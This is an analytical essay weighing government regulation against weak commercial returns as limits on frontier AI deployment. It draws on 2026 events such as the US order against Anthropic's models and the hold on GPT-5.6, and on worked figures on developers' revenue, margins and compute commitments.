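# Regulation or weak commercial returns: which is more likely to constrain frontier AI deployment

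## What it means to constrain frontier AI deployment

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Two of them had very different problems in 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users worldwide, and the main one, Claude Fable 5, did not return until 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In December, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), reprinted from The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's revenue had not grown for two months.

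In the first case, a government took a model off the market. In the second, the products stayed available, but customers did not raise their spending as much as OpenAI had expected. Either kind of trouble could limit how much people use frontier AI in the coming years. Which is more likely to do so depends a good deal on what counts as a limit.

### Models, deployment and the two pathways

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term in much the same way in the *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used it more narrowly, for highly capable models that could threaten public safety, and acknowledged that their definition was not precise enough for regulation. Governments still disagree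 over key definitions and scope, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state and international rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The definition based on capability alone works better for comparing regulation with commercial returns, because the most capable models tend to be both the ones that worry officials and the ones that must earn back the largest investment.

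*Deployment* means making a model available to users, and it includes the scale and price at which they use it. It excludes training, the earlier process that produces the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish external deployment, to customers or the public, from internal deployment, where a developer uses the model itself. The distinction matters because a government can keep a model from the public while its developer continues to use it.

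*Formal regulation* is a statute, rule or legally binding order that governs AI developers or their models. The June order counts as formal regulation, although Congress had no part in it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

*Informal gating* is a government request without legal force that a developer follows in deciding when, or to whom, to release a model. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, a constraint that a count of statutes alone would miss. CNA's *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6* explains that an executive order had set up a voluntary framework under which developers offer certain models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The delay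 may not have been entirely voluntary, since OpenAI had just seen the order to its competitor. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* also reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned OpenAI by telephone against going ahead without sign-off from more agencies.

A *market-driven slowdown* is less deployment, or slower growth of it, because revenue or outside funding does not cover the cost. A fall in share prices counts only if it leads a developer or its suppliers to buy less computing power, charge more or drop a product. OpenAI's flat autumn is so far only a warning sign. The company said it had ended the third quarter with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, which gives it time before it would have to cut back.

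Developers can also hold back for reasons that are neither legal nor commercial. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September urging a slower pace, and that the heads of several competing laboratories agreed with him. Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed that the company had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Such a decision should count as a regulatory or commercial constraint only if fear of a coming law or a lack of money explains it.

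The last term, *binding constraint*, comes from economics and means the limit that holds deployment down now, so that easing any other limit would change nothing. Computing power has looked like one for much of 2026. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* reports three examples. In March Anthropic began to throttle access at busy times, and OpenAI shut its video generator, Sora, to free scarce capacity. In April GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, stopped taking new subscribers for its programming bot. Looser regulation would not have let these companies serve those customers any sooner.

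A constraint is "binding" in this sense if it changes what companies deploy or when, whether or not it is legally binding. A statute changes nothing if it forbids what no company could have afforded to do anyway, while a request with no legal force can delay a launch.

### Four things that can be held back

A constraint can affect whether a developer releases a model, who gets access to it, its price and how much it is used, or whether anyone builds a successor. Regulation and weak commercial returns each affect some of these more than others.

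Governments can constrain deployment fastest by restricting release, as the June order showed. The text of the order restricted only who could have the models, but Anthropic withdrew them completely because it could not sort its users by nationality. Weak returns rarely prevent release, because a company that has already paid to train a model has good reason to sell it as long as customers pay more than it costs to run.

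GPT-5.6 is the clearer example of control over who gets a model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during the preview. Access also depends on what customers can pay, but that seldom requires anyone's approval.

Market pressure naturally acts on price and volume. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in November, it mistakenly undercharged for usage. Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that, once the error was corrected, subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster on the largest version. If that means each task now counts for 1.4 times as much, the same fee buys about 29% less use. The model stayed on sale to everyone, and no official was involved. The change corrected a mistake and was not a sign of distress, but a developer short of money would reduce usage in the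 same way.

Poor profitability can also go with more deployment, for as long as investors cover the losses. By July the leading developers were offering discounts of up to 75% to win customers from one another, according to Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility*.

Government pressure can also reduce the volume of use. To get Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic trained a new safety filter, which it acknowledged blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

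Weak commercial returns and regulation can both constrain the next frontier model. *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) explains that each step in capability needs more expensive computing power, and that the big funders cut back if profitable uses do not arrive soon. This affects the next model first, since the current one already exists. The nearest legal equivalent is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Congress has not passed. Two House members from opposite parties introduced it in July with four co-sponsors. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

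### Probability, size and duration

Three quantities describe any constraint: how probable it is, how much deployment it removes while it lasts, and for how long. Multiplied together they give an expected loss:

expected loss = probability × share of deployment removed × duration

The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the ranking can turn over.

| | Chance of starting within a year | Deployment removed while it lasts | Duration | Expected loss, in years of deployment | Chance of at least one in five years |
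|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short hold on a new model | 80% | 10% | 3 weeks | 0.005 | almost 100% |
| Deep investment slump | 10% | 30% | 2 years | 0.06 | 41% |

A short government hold is eight times as likely as a slump, but the expected loss of deployment from a slump is about thirteen times as large. The slump's expected loss stays larger unless its yearly chance drops below roughly 0.8%. Even five such holds in one year would remove only about 3% of that year's deployment. Two people may therefore agree on every number in the table even if one thinks regulation is more likely to constrain deployment and the other thinks a slump is more important. A hold that became a lasting ban would change the ranking, because short government interventions score lowest on duration.

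The size of the loss is hard to measure because it is the gap between actual deployment and what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes. OpenAI's November figure was nearly 20% below its own outlook for the quarter, but that outlook was only what the company hoped for. Usage could even have grown in those months if prices fell. The loss is also smaller when users can switch to a substitute. The June order covered Anthropic's two newest models but not its older ones, so many users who lost the best tool could still use the second best.

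The length of a delay has to be judged against the short life of a frontier model. OpenAI announced the hold on GPT-5.6 on 26 June and released the model to the public 13 days later, on 9 July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). GPT-6 followed in September, so the delay noticeably shortened the two or three months that GPT-5.6 had as OpenAI's leading model.

"More likely" also needs a time span, and both one year and five years from December 2026 are useful here. A 10% yearly chance compounds to 41% over five years if the chance stays the same and the years are independent, which partly explains why the last column of the table looks much less lopsided than the first.

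The rest of the difference comes from the time horizon. Over one year, OpenAI can draw on its cash. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, but most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump keeps his veto until January 2029, as National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out. A five-year horizon includes a new president and the end of the decade, by which time OpenAI has committed to buy around $750 billion of computing capacity, fifteen times its current annualised revenue. A confident answer for 2027 may therefore be a poor guide to 2031, for both regulation and commercial returns.

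### Four terms from the accounts

*Annualised revenue* is recent revenue scaled up to a year. OpenAI adds the revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026) describes the result as what the company would take in if the latest period repeated all year. The revenue booked over the past twelve months can be far lower. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that its advertising business had reached a $3 billion annual rate based on a single day, Cyber Monday, which implies about $8 million in advertising revenue that day. She warned her audience not to make too much of the figure.

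*Inference* is running a trained model to answer users. Each answer uses chip time and electricity, so an AI company's costs grow with use, whereas an ordinary software company can serve one more user for almost nothing. Models that work through a problem step by step before answering need more computing power for each reply.

*Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI developer is mostly inference. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025) reports that Anthropic's gross margin was minus 94% in 2024, meaning the company spent $1.94 on servers for each dollar of revenue. When the margin is negative, growth increases the loss. A developer with a positive margin can still lose money overall, because it also has to pay for research, staff and the training of its next model. Published computing costs often combine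 inference and training. Anthropic's were 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, but this includes training, so subtracting it from 100% does not give the gross margin.

*Capital expenditure*, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, spend heavily on these. A developer that rents its machines bears the same cost through compute commitments, which are contracts to buy capacity in future years. Companies have to commit to much of this capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and the risk of weak returns comes largely from that uncertainty.

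### Where the disagreement lies

Some well-known economists think weak returns will constrain deployment before regulation does. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Krugman doubts that the companies building data centres can capture enough of AI's benefits to repay what they are spending. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, quoted in Hendrix's *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026), calls this a "basic math problem". He compares an expected $5 trillion of investment by 2030 with revenue that was in the tens of billions when he spoke in April.

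Those who expect regulation to constrain deployment tend to argue more cautiously. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review think frontier safety bills will gain real momentum in the new Congress, but they also warn of gridlock. James Pethokoukis, a commentator who had long doubted that governments would do much to delay AI, came to see a slowdown as a realistic possibility in Faster, Please!'s *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*.

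A third camp thinks neither regulation nor weak commercial returns will matter much. In *Nothing Can Stop the AI Revolution*, Cowen answers "Not much" when asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, though he grants that one or more of the big AI companies might go bankrupt.

The fourth position is that something other than regulation or weak returns already constrains deployment. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads a Google product for developers, called computing power the "rate limit" on AI's effect on the economy, in a post covered by PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* (2026). Prices support his claim, since the cost of renting Nvidia's H100 chip on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

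Krugman and Cowen are answering different questions, since Krugman is writing about investors and a recession and Cowen about the long-term course of a technology. Both would be right if a crash cut deployment for two years but left the path to 2040 mostly intact. The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026) quotes Ruchir Sharma, an investor and author, who expects something similar, with damage that is "severe but not permanent".

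The constraints also affect one another. Leicht argued that when AI progress stalls, whether for lack of profit or for technical reasons, politicians lose interest in regulating it and industry pushes harder to remove existing rules. On this view, a slump would make new law less likely. Chip scarcity, meanwhile, may be making developers' finances look stronger than they otherwise would. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Pethokoukis cites in Instapundit's *America’s AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI charge far more than they could if supply met demand. If he is right, the end of the chip shortage would let developers serve more people, but prices would fall and weak returns would begin to show.

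## The arithmetic of profit and loss for an AI developer

Whether lower prices would push a developer into loss depends on how much money it has to recover and how long it has to do so. A developer pays to train a frontier model before anyone can use it, and the revenue arrives over the months in which the model is on sale. One model therefore resembles any other investment. It breaks even when:

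months in service × monthly volume × (price − serving cost) = training cost + share of overheads

Volume is how much use customers pay for, which developers usually count in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. Serving cost is the cost of inference per unit of that use. Overheads include salaries, marketing and offices.

Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train, brings in $500 million a month and costs $200 million a month to serve. Before overheads, the developer recovers $300 million a month and breaks even after 10 months. If a rival's better model takes all its customers after 6 months, the developer has recovered $1.8 billion and loses the other $1.2 billion.

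A price cut reduces a developer's margin by a larger percentage than it reduces the price. If the price falls 30% while volume and serving cost stay the same, the developer loses $150 million of revenue a month. Its monthly margin halves, and break-even takes 20 months. Volume would have to double to restore the old margin.

| Illustrative case | Monthly revenue | Monthly serving cost | Monthly margin | Months to break even |
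|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $500m | $200m | $300m | 10 |
| Price falls 30%, same volume | $350m | $200m | $150m | 20 |
| Price falls 30%, volume doubles | $700m | $400m | $300m | 10 |
| Free users cause half the serving cost, and the developer drops them | $500m | $100m | $400m | 7.5 |

### How long a model keeps earning

GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for about four months, from August to December 2025. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) calculated whether that was long enough to make a profit. They wrote the paper for Epoch AI, a research group that has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper treats everything OpenAI sold in those months as one product because OpenAI's costs are known only for the company as a whole.

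Estimated revenue was $6 billion and estimated inference costs were $4 billion, which leaves a gross profit of $2 billion and a gross margin of about 30%. Staff, marketing and administration costs used up roughly all the gross profit. OpenAI had also spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At about $500 million of gross profit a month, it would have needed ten months to earn that back.

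The $5 billion is the most debatable figure. Sevilla and colleagues counted only spending after April 2025, when OpenAI released its previous reasoning model, o3. An earlier starting date would make the loss larger. But some of the research will have helped later models, so part of its cost should be assigned to them. Even half of the $5 billion, though, would have exceeded GPT-5's gross profit.

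Competition shortened GPT-5's commercial life, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Anthropic has also replaced its models quickly, with those less than six months old bringing in over 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the share prospectus quoted in *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), from the company finance newsletter OnlyCFO. Many of the customers using these models had presumably switched from an older Anthropic model. That is much better for Anthropic than losing them to a rival, but it still has to recover the cost of developing the newer model.

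A government hold also shortens a model's time in service if rivals keep to their own schedules. In the example, a 13-day delay like the one to GPT-5.6 would cost about $130 million, or 4% of the training cost. Longer delays could do real commercial damage. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in August that developers who hold back their best models give competitors time to catch up, earn less from each chip and then cannot outbid others for more computing power (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*). If he is right, regulation can cause some of the weak returns that people might otherwise blame on the market.

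### Price competition and open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a company that rents chips can sell access to one without having paid for its training. Its price only has to cover the cost of serving. Patel estimates that computing capacity costs $10–15 million a year per megawatt of data-centre power. He thinks almost anyone can earn more than that by serving Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, whereas Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. The difference is what customers pay for a better model, and it has to cover all of Anthropic's research.

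Closed models earn this premium with a lead of only about four months over open ones, according to an Epoch AI estimate in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and the price gap can be far wider. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on China's DeepSeek.

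Open models can push prices down even if nobody switches to them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains this as bargaining, in which a closed developer has to offer better terms to keep a customer who has a credible alternative. Open models' market share therefore understates their effect on prices. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July and that Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September, though competition between the two companies could explain these cuts equally well.

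However, customers do not simply buy the cheapest model. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. If a price cut worked the same way, the 30% cut in the example would raise volume by about 2%, far less than the 100% needed. But the study compared different models, and the expensive ones tend to be better, so it cannot show how customers would respond if one model became cheaper and nothing else changed.

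Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, told Yeni Şafak that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI as long as use keeps growing at its current pace. The developer in the example could still lose money. With a tenth of the price and ten times the volume, its revenue would still be $500 million a month, but serving would cost $2 billion. Serving cost has to fall along with price. Anthropic says it has done this so far, and attributes its September price cuts partly to greater efficiency.

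Reliability also helps expensive models compete with cheaper ones. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) compares models by the cost of a completed task, which is the cost of one attempt multiplied by the expected number of attempts. PitchBook concludes that a model at a quarter of the price is no cheaper if it needs three tries. By its own formula, that model would still be 25% cheaper than one that succeeds on the first try, and the costs would be equal only at four tries. The conclusion holds if people must spend time checking the failures, as they often do.

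Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects competition to reduce margins without eliminating them. In February he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that AI would end up with three or four big developers, as cloud computing has. He had in mind a Cournot equilibrium, a standard model of a few firms that each decide how much to supply. If the firms are equal, their margin as a share of price is 1 ÷ (number of firms × price elasticity), where elasticity is the percentage by which use falls when price rises 1%. At an elasticity of 1, three firms would keep a margin of 33% and ten firms 10%.

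Open-weight models threaten this result because any number of companies can sell the same one. Amodei answers that frontier models differ in ways customers care about. That should hold while the leaders keep improving. *Unit economics vs the singularity* argues that if progress slowed, developers might compete on price, since customers can switch easily and competitors can use distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Anthropic's prospectus attributes 5–7% of its revenue in 2026 to companies that broke its usage policies, and OnlyCFO thinks most of this revenue came from distillation.

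### Profitable models in a loss-making company

Amodei has long argued that developers lose money because they are growing. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure* reports one version of his example, in which a model that cost $100 million to train earns $200 million the next year, while its developer spends $1 billion on the successor and loses $800 million. In his February example, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, for a profit of $2 billion over its life. Meanwhile, the developer spends $10 billion on the next model and loses $7 billion that year.

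A model pays for itself if its lifetime gross profit exceeds its development cost. The company makes money in a given year only if the ratio of that profit to that cost is also larger than the factor by which development costs grow from one model to the next. In Amodei's February example, the model earns 3 times its development cost but the next one costs 10 times as much, so the company loses money that year.

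GPT-5 fails even the easier test, because its gross profit was about 40% of its development cost, according to figures from Sevilla and colleagues. Growth alone therefore does not explain OpenAI's losses in late 2025.

Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 support Amodei. It took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That left a gross profit of $13.9 billion, almost twice its entire computing bill for 2025, which was $7.3 billion according to a Wall Street Journal figure quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Six months of gross profit would therefore have covered the computing cost of developing the models it sold in early 2026, even if the whole 2025 bill had gone into them, though this leaves out researchers' pay. The chip shortage probably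 also improved these figures.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in presenting training as optional. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* points out that each reports its profit with and without training costs, and that OpenAI was on track for a small operating profit this year before training costs. Dwarkesh Patel objected to Amodei that a developer that skipped the next model would make a profit for two months and then lose its margin, because it would no longer have the best model. On this view, much of the spending on training is closer to maintenance than to expansion. OnlyCFO calculates that reclassifying half of Anthropic's research and development spending as cost of sales, a share chosen only for illustration, lowers its gross margin from about 85% to 55.5%.

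Amodei accepts that a developer cannot stop training, but expects the growth in spending to level off. He said the industry's computing capacity is tripling every year and the economy cannot grow at anything like that rate. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) projects that the cost of a frontier training run will rise from $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion in 2030, or to $38 billion if memory chips stay scarce. In either case, the cost would roughly double every year. Anthropic's total spending on computing is growing faster, quadrupling every year according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If a developer released one big model a year and each earned 3 times its cost, it would make money if costs doubled every year and lose money if they quadrupled.

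Developers do not seem able to pass the whole increase on to customers. Across 18 models, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that a 1% higher training cost was associated with a 0.43% higher price. At that rate, doubling the training cost in the example would raise the price by about 35% and move break-even from 10 months to nearly 13, if volume and serving cost stayed the same. The sample is small, and the result is barely statistically significant. Serving cost may well rise too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that a given level of performance gets cheaper every year, while the cost of running the best available model rises because the newest performance gains need much more inference.

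Even a developer that cared only about profit might keep raising its training budget. Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, models customers who each start buying once a model is good enough for them. A larger model attracts more customers but costs more to train and run, so there is a most profitable size. Merrill calculates that when computing power is the limit, this size grows almost in proportion to the computation a dollar buys, and total training cost grows more slowly than the square of that amount. If chips became twice as efficient, the most profitable training budget could rise, though by less than four times. The theory does not show whether any developer's models are near the most profitable size now.

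### Free users, fixed contracts and outside money

Free users add to serving cost and bring in little revenue. OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, and only about $4.5 billion of it served paying users, according to press reports collected by Sevilla and colleagues. With revenue of $13.1 billion, that implies a margin of about 66% on paying customers and 33% overall. Free access also serves as advertising, and OpenAI now recovers some of the cost of free access through adverts. Anthropic would gain much less from cutting free access, because it accounted for at most 7% of the company's computing costs in the first half of 2026.

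Subscribers who pay a flat fee can also cost more than they bring in. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) estimates that one complex question to Claude Opus 4.6 could use several dollars' worth of hidden reasoning, and concludes that flat fees are unsustainable. But the estimate uses the list price of $25 per million tokens, and Anthropic's own cost is presumably well below that. The estimate shows why developers set usage limits, but it doesn't show that they lose money on the average subscriber.

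A developer with fixed computing contracts can lose money if it overestimates demand. In another of Amodei's simplified examples, a developer pays $100 billion a year for computing and uses half of it to serve customers, who bring in $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If customers brought in only $90 billion, the developer would lose $10 billion under the same contracts, even though its models would be just as good. Amodei said a developer that bought on the largest scale could go bankrupt if its forecast was off by a single year.

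Anthropic has taken on considerable financial risk. It has committed to spend $895 billion through 2045, with nearly $450 billion due by the end of 2030, according to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). But many of its customers can leave whenever they like, as Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending.

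A developer that cannot cover its costs needs investors to pay the difference. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually* estimates that private investors could fund only about one more round, of perhaps $250–500 billion, but that a stock market listing would let the losses continue. Anthropic listed in November, though it did not urgently need cash, since at the end of June it still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Wang and Chen (2026) warn in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that the valuations of private AI developers may rest on optimistic margins and on circular financing, in which suppliers invest in a developer that then spends the money with them. This funding could disappear just when a developer needs it, because a fall in demand would hurt the suppliers too.

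### From losses to less deployment

Even a developer that is losing money has good reason to keep selling a model it has already trained. After the 30% price cut in the example, the model still brings in $150 million a month more than it costs to serve. The price would have to fall by 60% before the developer did better by withdrawing it.

Fixed contracts make withdrawal even less likely. A developer that must pay for its chips whether or not it uses them saves little by serving fewer people, so it should be willing to sell spare capacity cheaply. If weak demand left it with idle chips, total use could rise for a while as prices fell.

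A developer would more naturally cut training than deployment. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* argues that a developer with a 50% gross margin can pay for all its computing if it uses half to serve customers and half for research. Its revenue falls short if it needs three times as much capacity next year and wants to use as much computing for research now as it will use to serve customers then. That research alone would take 1.5 times all the computing power it has now. If growth stopped, the existing business could cover its own costs.

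If only one developer cut training, it would soon lose customers to its rivals. If a funding shortage forced all of them to cut at once, each model would stay competitive for longer and have more time to earn back its cost. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts customer spending on Claude and GPT models at almost $10 billion a month, which is plenty to keep existing models running. Open-weight developers would probably catch up, though, and prices would fall further. People would keep using AI, but models would improve more slowly.

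Developers would probably cut free use next. That would reduce deployment, even if it cost them hardly any revenue, and free use accounts for almost half of OpenAI's inference spending. The number of developers could also shrink. If one went bankrupt, whoever bought its models would have the same reason to keep selling them. But the remaining developers would face less competition and could charge more, which would reduce use somewhat.

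Losses would reduce paid deployment if prices no longer covered the developer's avoidable costs. The developer would then have to raise prices or tighten usage limits. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicts that today's subsidies will end because shareholders will demand wider margins. Some customers would use less, and others might move to cheaper models. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* predicts that frontier models will become premium products for a minority with demanding work. That would reduce deployment of frontier models, but not necessarily overall use of AI.

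A developer may also move chips from serving customers to research because research looks more valuable, and Dylan Patel thinks the leading developers have begun to do this. This shift would reduce deployment even though serving customers was profitable, so it should not count as a market-driven slowdown.

A developer would make its deepest cuts when it could give up computing capacity and stop paying for it, because it would then keep the capacity only if revenue covered the full cost of the chips. Anthropic's first big opportunity to do this is under its contract with SpaceXAI, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. That contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft run until at least 2033, and it can leave them only if the supplier fails to deliver or breaks the terms. So as long as Anthropic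 can keep paying, it would still have a great deal of capacity to fill in a bad year.

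## What the developers' accounts show

How long a developer can keep paying for chips depends on its revenue, losses and savings. Anthropic had to publish all three before it could sell shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks and interviews.

Anthropic's figures are the more reliable because a company is legally liable for false statements in a share prospectus. But Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company's interim accounts for 2026 are unaudited. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate.

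| | OpenAI | Anthropic (prospectus, unaudited) |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | about $10bn (leak) | $17.0bn |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of $10.9bn (leak) | profit of $2.5bn |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% (leak) | 15% |
| Savings at the end of September | more than $130bn "on its balance sheet" (company statement) | $131.9bn in cash and short-term investments |
| Compute commitments to the end of 2030 | about $750bn (press report) | $447.5bn, including a little non-compute spending |
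| Yearly commitments ÷ (third-quarter revenue × 4) | 4.7 | 1.7 |

The last row spreads each company's commitments evenly over four years. On that measure, OpenAI's contracts are nearly three times as heavy as Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's revenue and losses

Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in an interview that annualised revenue was close to $50 billion at the end of September. The November figure, also about $50 billion, comes from the leak to The Wall Street Journal that Hindustan Times reprinted. NDTV Profit calculates that the shortfall of nearly 20% implies an internal outlook of around $62 billion and a gap of $12 billion, or $1 billion a month.

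OpenAI's quarterly revenue will probably still rise. Annualised revenue of $50 billion amounts to $12.5 billion a quarter, 25% more than OpenAI took in from July to September, because sales surged late in that period after the launch of GPT-6. If nothing changes, the stall won't show in quarterly revenue until early 2027.

Annualised revenue also depends on what a company counts. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026) reports that a figure of $70 billion was circulating for OpenAI in late September. The explanation given for the $20 billion difference was that the higher figure included partners' gross revenue. Anthropic counts the share that cloud resellers keep as its own revenue, then records it as a marketing expense. Partner fees and marketing together were about 19% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so its lead over OpenAI may be somewhat smaller than the table shows.

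OpenAI's loss of $10.9 billion comes from an investor presentation on 10 November, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) describes based on press reports. The loss equals 109% of revenue, so it appears to be an adjusted figure, which normally excludes costs such as share-based pay. It should therefore be compared with Anthropic's adjusted profit of $2.5 billion, not with the unadjusted loss of $567 million that most press comparisons use.

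OpenAI's margin improved from −150% in the second quarter, but its loss grew by $0.8 billion. Revenue rose by about $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, so each extra dollar of sales came with $1.24 of extra spending. Some of that spending was presumably on training future models, but growth of this kind does not reduce the amount OpenAI needs from investors.

Investors have become less generous. OpenAI cut the size of its latest funding round and its target valuation. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* reports that the company raised a first $11 billion of a possible $20 billion. The full $20 billion would cover less than two quarters of losses at the third-quarter rate.

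### How long OpenAI's money could last

Spread evenly over 2027–2030, OpenAI's compute commitments come to:

$750 billion ÷ 4 = $187.5 billion a year

$187.5 billion ÷ $50 billion = 3.75

The contracts would cost 3.75 times OpenAI's current annualised revenue and more than twice its current total spending, which was about $21 billion in the third quarter, or $84 billion a year.

This sum leaves out growth. If OpenAI books $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and grows by 80% a year, its revenue over the following four years will total about $750 billion. OpenAI has told investors to expect $105 billion in 2027, according to Freedom Bunker. To book that much, it would need annualised revenue to average more than twice its November level. Growth of 40% a year after that would reach the same four-year total. Either path would cover only computing, leaving nothing for staff or other costs.

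An even spread is also unrealistic, because suppliers usually charge for capacity as they deliver it. The bill should therefore be smaller in 2027 and larger in 2030. Some of the contracts may have exit clauses or depend on data centres that suppliers have not yet built.

A second sum shows how long OpenAI's savings would last:

$130 billion ÷ $10.9 billion a quarter = about 12 quarters

That would take OpenAI to the autumn of 2029. But the company did not say all of the $130 billion was cash it could spend. An operating loss also leaves out purchases of equipment and deposits on future capacity. Most importantly, the estimate assumes the loss stays the same even as the compute contracts grow. New funding or faster sales growth would make the money last longer.

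If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $50 billion a year and computing cost $187.5 billion a year from January 2027, its savings would cover the $137.5 billion annual shortfall for about 11 months. A gradual schedule is more plausible. The same $750 billion total could be spread as $75 billion in 2027, $150 billion in 2028, $225 billion in 2029 and $300 billion in 2030. With flat revenue and no other costs, OpenAI would then have almost nothing left at the end of 2028. Salaries and other expenses would use up the savings sooner.

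A shortage of money is unlikely to force OpenAI to cut back in 2027 unless its contracts require unusually large early payments. Over five years, OpenAI needs either several more years of rapid growth or new terms from its suppliers.

### Anthropic's loss and its shortage of chips

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026 and then lost $567 million in the third. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company attributed the change mainly to computing capacity it had rented at short notice, which cost far more than capacity under its long contracts. Anthropic also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter.

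The short-notice capacity cost $5 billion, half of Anthropic's spending on computing in the quarter. Anthropic rented it because customers wanted more than its existing machines could supply. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* quotes the company as expecting to use more of this capacity in the near term. A developer with weak demand would have had no reason to pay such prices, at least for serving customers.

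The shortage is hurting Anthropic's efficiency, though. Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware, and about $1.71 in the third, calculated from that quarter's figures.

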